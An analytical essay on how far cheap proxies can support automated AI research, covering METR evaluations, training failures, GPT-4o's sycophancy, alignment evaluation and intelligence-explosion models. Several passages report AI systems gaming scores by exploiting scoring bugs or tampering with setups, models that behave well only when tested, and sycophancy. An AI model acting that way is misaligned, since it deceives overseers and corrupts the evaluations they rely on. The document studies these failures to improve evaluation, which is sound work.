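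Research on training data probably has a good cheap proxy, since small runs correctly predict which of two corpora is better about four times in five, at least for models of a billion parameters.

Greenblatt thinks that little of the research AI companies do today is easy and cheap to verify. Most machine-learning research either needs an expensive evaluation or takes good judgement to choose the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. He isn't sure how large each share is.

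The areas also differ in whether researchers have to measure capability. Efficiency work keeps the model the same, so measuring time and cost is enough. Pretraining researchers can use perplexity. In other areas, the obvious test is to give the model difficult tasks and see how well it does, but this gets slower as models improve. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, a test hard enough to show further progress takes a very long time to run, so the developer has to speed it up or find a substitute.

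This argument slightly overstates how good the proxies are for efficiency work and pretraining. Quantisation can change many answers without changing the average score, and perplexity is a poor way to compare training data. But the argument explains why a proxy that works today may stop working. For example, a benchmark of one-hour tasks is little help in comparing two models that can both do all of them.

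*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on the quality of their feedback, combining its author's judgement with ratings from three AI models. Training and inference efficiency scores 9.1, pretraining algorithms and scaffolding score 7.5 each, and alignment theory scores 1.4. The five capability areas average 7.5, and the five safety areas average 3.4.

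These scores are rough impressions from about a week's work, and they measure how clear the feedback is, not how cheap it is. Pretraining algorithms, for example, score well on feedback but only 2.1 on a separate scale where a low score means that computing power limits progress more than labour does.

### Abilities that show only over long tasks

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Since May 2026, the page has carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

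METR's task set has too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Even with the extra tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate.

A developer who tested a change on those 31 tasks could detect only a large effect. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with 20 long tasks, a gain would have to be about 14 points to equal two standard errors.

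The tests also take time. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice the whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. Better engineering could remove some of that delay, but not the time the task itself takes. If a model needs a week for each attempt, a developer who waits for one result before designing the next experiment can do only about 50 experiments a year.

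Shorter tasks are the obvious substitute for long ones, but they can fail to measure the ability to detect and correct mistakes, which matters most in long tasks. Suppose two models each make a serious mistake in 10 percent of the hours they work. The first never detects its mistakes, while the second corrects nine out of ten of them in the following hour without losing any time. On one-hour tasks, both succeed 90 percent of the time, because the second model has no following hour in which to correct a mistake. On a 40-hour task, the first succeeds 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, of the time, and the second about 61 percent.

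Longer tasks with automatic scoring would solve only part of the problem. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of by an automatic test.

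### Faults that show only in the full run

A developer can time one training step in minutes, but a frontier run has to keep working for weeks or months. *K2-Horizon (2026)*, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how often training went wrong for a family of six open models. The main problem was loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. The engineers usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, saved about every 250 steps. When that failed, they went back to an earlier checkpoint.

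The last column of the table divides the number of rollbacks in pretraining by the number of training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3.7 billion | 22 trillion | 1 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion | 22 trillion | 43 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 22 trillion | 13 | 0.6 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 22 trillion | 5 | 0.2 |
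| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 15 trillion | 40 | 2.6 |

Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that resumed from step 199,500 and reached step 199,538. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a little later. The run then resumed more than 40 times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

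Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the model with 7 billion parameters was almost as unstable per token as the largest one. The data doesn't explain it either, because the 7-billion and 32-billion models were trained on the same text in the same order, yet the smaller one needed more than three times as many rollbacks. The largest model also had a different architecture from the others, and its data mixture changed partway through training. A developer who had tested only the 32-billion or 36-billion model would have expected a fairly smooth run.

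Loss was much more regular. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and after adjusting for their different final losses, their loss curves were nearly the same. Small runs can therefore forecast the loss well without showing how often the large run will fail on the way there. Even during the run, the size of the updates that the training software calculated, a natural warning sign, helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it.

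The software also ran differently at full size. The largest model's layers were split across groups of eight chips, the two middle-sized models used groups of two, and the three smallest didn't need to be split this way. A test on one of the smallest models would never have run the code that moves data within those groups, so it couldn't have caught a bug there, much as Hugging Face's small ablations couldn't catch the bug in its training run.

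### Behaviour that people have to judge

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which are benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality. The company describes these as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

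Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it was researching related issues. It chose to rely on good measurements over a few people's impressions. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

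The A/B test used the real model and real users, so the problem was the outcome it measured rather than a small model or an artificial task. It measured users' reactions, and people may enjoy an answer that agrees with them but be worse off for it later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (2025)* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

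The update also trained the model on the same kind of feedback, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed they had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

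This one case is weak evidence that expert impressions are the better proxy, because it was picked out because the release went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how much weight their doubts deserve. Expert judgement is hardest to replace for problems that nobody has identified yet. Sycophancy, by contrast, is fairly easy to test for once someone has decided to look for it, and OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process.

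### Why nobody can run the decisive test for alignment

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that a central difficulty of alignment research is the lack of a direct way to measure success. Capability researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. The equivalent test of alignment would be to give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it did. No one can do this safely, so researchers test how honest models are, study their internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour or experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results mean for the system they care about.

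Researchers can't measure a proxy's reliability in the usual way for the most dangerous failures of very capable systems, because there are no past results on the target to compare the proxy with.

Several imperfect tests can together give strong evidence, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three tests misses 20 percent of misaligned models. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent. But if one misaligned model in ten recognises tests and behaves well during them, all three will miss about 10 percent, even if each test still misses 20 percent overall. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will overlook such shared weaknesses, especially when AI systems with the same training do the research.

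In most sciences, later results eventually expose a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

Much alignment research deals with less extreme failures, many of which can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of them, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train these failures out of models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

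The agents worked on one failure at a time, using three to five benchmarks for each. The score on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*-th root. A method that achieves 90 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, while one that achieves 50 percent on all three scores 50 percent. This discourages tailoring training to a single test. When the researchers used only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

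They then checked the methods against broader measurements. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

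This is good evidence that cheap proxies exist for some alignment work, because a gain that carries over to new questions, longer conversations and larger models is unlikely to be just a quirk of the original benchmarks. But each of these checks compares one proxy with another, so none of them shows how the models would behave in real use. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

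Their check for side effects is also fairly lenient. It covers only general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, so it would miss damage to other abilities. A method fails only if the trained model's whole 95 percent confidence interval lies below the original model's. On a 500-question test, a model that scored 60 percent before training would have to lose nearly 9 points for the method to fail.

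In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on the Petri tests, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the small gap is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results. It doesn't show that the two models are about equally safe in other respects.

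Anthropic, which ran the research programme behind the study, says the ten failures are narrower than those it deals with in its products. The benchmarks didn't cover political bias, for example. Some failures are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and that studying these could require many long runs. They worry that alignment research might then progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

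The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues restrict their claim to failures that researchers can already measure, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating work on the rest. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents looked for ways to train strong models under the supervision of weaker ones. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for known failures, but for unknown ones a developer would also need some reason to believe that the evaluations cover what matters.

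Ordinary use provides some of that feedback. OpenAI discovered its mistake with GPT-4o within days and reversed it. Chen and colleagues suggest using such experience to train a model that predicts each new generation's failures from what was known about the previous one. Developers could check these predictions at each release, but only for failures mild enough to survive and correct.

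## How far can automated AI research go on cheap proxies?

AI agents can already find real improvements to AI systems when a cheap test scores their work. But most of the gains in public experiments have been modest, and agents have mostly found them on models far smaller than the ones companies sell, with exceptions such as AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini. Researchers disagree about how much further this approach can go, partly because they disagree about how large an experiment must be for its result to apply to a frontier model.

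### Training on a score and searching against it

Developers can use a cheap measure to train AI agents, since reinforcement learning takes thousands of attempts and needs a score for each one. A trained agent can also try an idea, check its score on the measure and try another until the budget runs out.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested both uses on the same two tasks. One was to improve the code that trains a 124-million-parameter language model. The other was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, as applied to a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems.

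In the search experiment, a language model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round and wrote the code for them. Software then ran the code and reported the scores. From the second round on, the model received earlier results and had to produce both variations on successful ideas and new ones. The table shows the best results after ten rounds.

| Task | Starting code | Best code from the search | Best human code |
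|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train to a fixed loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human maths result came from students on a Stanford course, who were given the same task as an assignment. The training time came from a public contest whose entrants had been improving their code for a year and a half. So whether the search looks better than human experts depends heavily on how much work the humans had already done.

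A lead of 0.6 points over the best student is also small, given that the score was picked as the highest of about 500. The model came from the Qwen2.5-Math family, in which even random rewards have produced large gains, so the new method might help other models less.

In the training experiment, Si and colleagues used the same scores as rewards to teach a model with 30 billion parameters to propose better ideas. Its average idea improved, but its best idea in each round, which usually matters more to researchers, didn't. At the start, 51 of its 128 pretraining ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. An idea whose code failed to run scored zero, so the model could raise its average by proposing changes that were easy to implement.

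This training took about 8,700 pretraining experiments, each lasting up to 25 minutes on eight GPUs, for a total of at most about 29,000 GPU-hours. At the prices estimated earlier, the same number of billion-parameter runs would have cost $2 million to $10 million.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The contest in the table is the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. In April 2026, METR analysed the contest's first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Over those records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

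The official history credits four of the records jointly to an AI agent and a human. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow. Recent human records looked similar, but four cases are too few for a comparison.

METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and inventions for 1.6. Early progress therefore came largely from knowing the literature, which language models should be good at, while later progress depended more on invention.

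METR gives four reasons for caution about what the contest shows:

- **Contamination:** an agent may have seen the relevant ideas in its training data.
- **Survivorship:** the records don't include failed attempts by humans or agents.
- **Scale:** a change that helps at 124 million parameters may not help at 100 billion.
- **Composition:** pretraining is only one part of AI research, and nobody knows how faster progress there would combine with the rest.

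Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, shows why it is hard to judge whether a gain in small models will hold in larger ones. Two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were later trained with versions of it, so ideas from the contest can carry over to frontier models. But in Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon's advantage shrank as models grew.

### What $10,000 of agent work achieved

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) avoids the survivorship problem by running agents on the speedrun and counting everything they spend. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it.

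To estimate the human effort, METR interviewed two experienced contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours in total and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per percentage point. A language model's estimates for the other records, scaled up to match the interviews, gave about 16 hours per point. METR values this time at $150 an hour and rounds the result to $2,500 for each 1 percent speed-up.

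METR then gave six models the code from record 78, set in March 2026, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, with a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster, with a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. METR estimated that a human would have made training about 4 percent faster for $10,000.

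The horizons depend heavily on that estimate. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if 1 percent costs a human $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The speed-ups are small and don't depend on the estimate.

Even if an agent beats a human at $1,000, a developer can't get unlimited progress by rerunning it. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. A second run mostly looks for the same kinds, and the first has already found the easy ones. The maintainer of the contest described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with knobs, while human entries more often changed the architecture or the system.

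METR thinks its setup wasted money on unnecessary experiments, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the maximum speed-up much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a more favourable result from the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents beat a human baseline in a large automated search on the speedrun.

### Autoresearch and the step to a larger model

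Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an agent a similar task in early 2026 with a system he called autoresearch. It works in a loop:

1. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model.
2. It trains the model for at most five minutes.
3. If the validation loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12, and it trained 11 percent faster.

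This is better evidence than a score on the small model alone, because Karpathy checked the changes on a model the agent hadn't used. But the larger model was still small, and the 11 percent is the combined effect of 20 changes, some of which may have done nothing or even some harm.

The five-minute limit also makes the agent optimise for one particular chip, as adlrocha points out in *Auto-research*. A faster chip processes more text in five minutes, so a different model size or batch size may do best on it.

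In a 10.5-hour session that adlrocha describes, the agent lowered the loss by 2.82 percent, and the largest gain came from halving the batch size. Smaller batches allow more training steps in five minutes, which matters a lot in such a short run. Frontier runs have time for many more steps and usually use very large batches, so this gain seems unlikely to carry over.

The agent also found a group of parameters to which nobody had applied regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training text too closely. Correcting an oversight like that seems more likely to help at other sizes. Both changes lowered the same five-minute loss, so the agent couldn't tell from the score which one would still help at other sizes.

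### What heavy search does to an imperfect proxy

An agent that tries hundreds of options makes the winner's curse worse. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the speedrun code. If none of them had helped and the measured training time varied randomly by 0.5 percent, the fastest would still appear about 1.6 percent faster than average, as large as the best real gain METR found.

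Timing each variant eight times would cut the false gain to about 0.55 percent. METR told its agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, but the agents' raw scores still overstated their progress. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their code.

METR ran at least 40 repeats of every solution that was claimed to make progress. At about 86 seconds a run on eight chips, 40 repeats take under eight GPU-hours, or about $11 to $23 at the rental prices used earlier, whereas a frontier training run is too expensive to check this way.

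Heavy search can also produce changes that really improve the score but are of little use elsewhere. Some of the agents' changes worked only close to the exact loss at which the contest stops timing, and the maintainer said he would reject those as brittle. He would accept about 70 percent of the agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The useful gains were therefore roughly 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

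An agent may also discover a fault in the test. Suppose one idea in 500 exploits such a fault and scores higher than any idea that doesn't. A researcher who tests 25 ideas has a 5 percent chance of finding one that does, while an agent that tests 700 has a 75 percent chance. An agent that finds one keeps the change and builds on it, so every later result depends on the fault. Repeating the test doesn't expose the fault, because the exploit works every time.

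In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear cases of AI systems getting impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the setup. When asked, the systems correctly identified this behavior as contrary to what the users wanted.

Si and colleagues had to change their evaluation after several ideas accidentally gave a model access to the text it was supposed to predict. METR saw attempts to cheat in early versions of its speedrun task, so it moved the timing and scoring into files that the agents couldn't edit. Precautions like these work against faults that someone has already noticed.

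### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that had no fixed score to work towards. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write its own paper, with $3,000 for the language model and a separate allowance for GPUs. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

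The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, then tested them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially. These datasets were in effect poor proxies, and the agents trusted them too much, presenting weak negative results as real findings.

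Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They spent less than half of their language model budget, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

The agents did have a cheap measure of quality, because Kirgis and colleagues told them to get reviews from other AI systems. In dozens of revision rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A criticism that the experiment doesn't answer the question is much harder to act on than a loss that is 0.01 too high, even if both are accurate.

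Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

Agents may be getting better at the judgement these projects require. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an Anthropic test that compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and making one good decision is easier than directing a project for six days.

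### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If AI systems could do the work of many researchers, a company might have far more ideas than it could afford to test. In METR's speedrun experiment, a small example of this, running experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors, by contrast, had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

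Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study whether this would stop progress from feeding on itself. By an intelligence explosion they mean explosive growth in the quality of a company's algorithms, with its chips held fixed. In their model, algorithm quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute, L is research labour by humans or AI systems, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, λ adjusts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant.

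The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. The table applies their formula for F with compute held fixed, both inputs weighted equally, and research effort starting at 1.

| Increase in research labour | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times | 35 | 2.0 | 1 |
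| 1,000 times | 330 | 2.0 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, more labour keeps adding to research effort, and an explosion happens if φ + λ exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, effort soon reaches a ceiling set by the available compute. An explosion would then require φ alone to exceed 1, meaning each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

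They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and employees from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as an experiment.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
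| What research needs | A quantity of compute | A number of experiments near frontier size |
| Cost of one experiment | Falls as chips improve | Rises as final training runs grow |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Conclusion | Labour can replace compute | Labour can't replace experiments |
| Assumption about proxies | A small run of a given size stays useful | Useful runs must grow with the frontier |

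A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same history because they define the price of an experiment differently. The first uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to salaries. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, which looks like substituting it for staff. The second uses the price of an experiment of a fixed size relative to the final training run, which rose because final runs grew so quickly. Companies seem to have kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them.

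### How small an experiment can be

Whitfill and Wu's second version contains a term for the reliability of proxies. The number of useful experiments is

E = x × (research compute / compute of a frontier run)

If a company can rely on experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, x is 1,000. They point out that x doesn't affect their conclusion as long as it stays fixed, because the compute needed for each experiment still grows in proportion to the compute of a frontier run.

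Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for research, and its final run also uses 1,000. If experiments of 1 unit each are reliable, it can run 1,000 of them. Both amounts then grow 100-fold. If 1-unit experiments are still reliable, the company can run 100,000. But if a reliable experiment needs a thousandth of the new final run's compute, each takes 100 units, and the company can still run only 1,000.

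In the first case, x has risen from 1,000 to 100,000, as fast as the size of the final run. The frontier run's compute then cancels out of the formula, and the second version becomes the same as the first. The dispute is therefore largely about whether researchers can keep extrapolating from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the frontier run's compute.

Earlier results suggest that no single x applies to all AI research. The step up in compute was 300-fold in Marin's loss forecast, about 50-fold in DataDecide's choice of training data, and only two- or threefold in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning forecasts. A kernel that produces the same output as the one it replaces needs no extrapolation about model quality. None of these studies measured whether x rises as frontier models grow.

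Those who expect fast progress to continue argue that good researchers can get more from the same compute. Whitfill and Wu, who cite Tom Davidson's summary of the debate, describe how more labour could go into choosing better ideas, designing experiments more carefully and using small runs to improve the larger ones. AI systems might also become better than people at extrapolating from small runs, which would raise x. Opponents argue that ideas eventually have to pass a large, expensive test, however well researchers choose them.

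Whitfill and Wu's data aren't enough to answer this question. They have only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. A different but constant ratio would cause little error, but a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong, because the assumption means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

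Later work hasn't resolved the question either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. It cites estimates that returns to research in three areas of AI are high enough for progress to speed up, but says the limited data suggests a software-only explosion is unlikely if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits on experimental compute out of its model, so its results apply only if those limits don't matter.

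### A threshold of 15 percent

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes another approach. It asks how much each new model would have to speed up research for progress in AI capabilities to accelerate without more people or chips. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

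The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. It puts the return to research at about 1 and the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. Each additional point on the index then has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads this over a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025:

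4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but the effect of each point should grow as models improve.

The 6.5 comes from the effect of extra training compute. Using it for algorithms assumes that a change worth twice the compute in a small model is worth twice the compute in a large one. The paper acknowledges that Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this often isn't true. If the proportional gains agents found on small models were half as large at the frontier, the 6.5 would become 3.25 and the threshold would rise to about 31 percent. If agents instead found changes whose benefits grow with scale, the threshold would fall.

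The paper predicts that agents will probably speed up research more in areas where results are cheap to check, such as inference and elicitation, than in architecture research. Progress could therefore be fast at first and then slow down. By Amdahl's law, if agents can improve only a process that takes half of a system's compute, they can at most double the system's efficiency.

To find out how strongly compute limits research, the paper suggests that companies randomly give some teams more staff or more experimental compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also record how large an experiment had to be before its result held up in the final model, and check whether that size rises from one model generation to the next.
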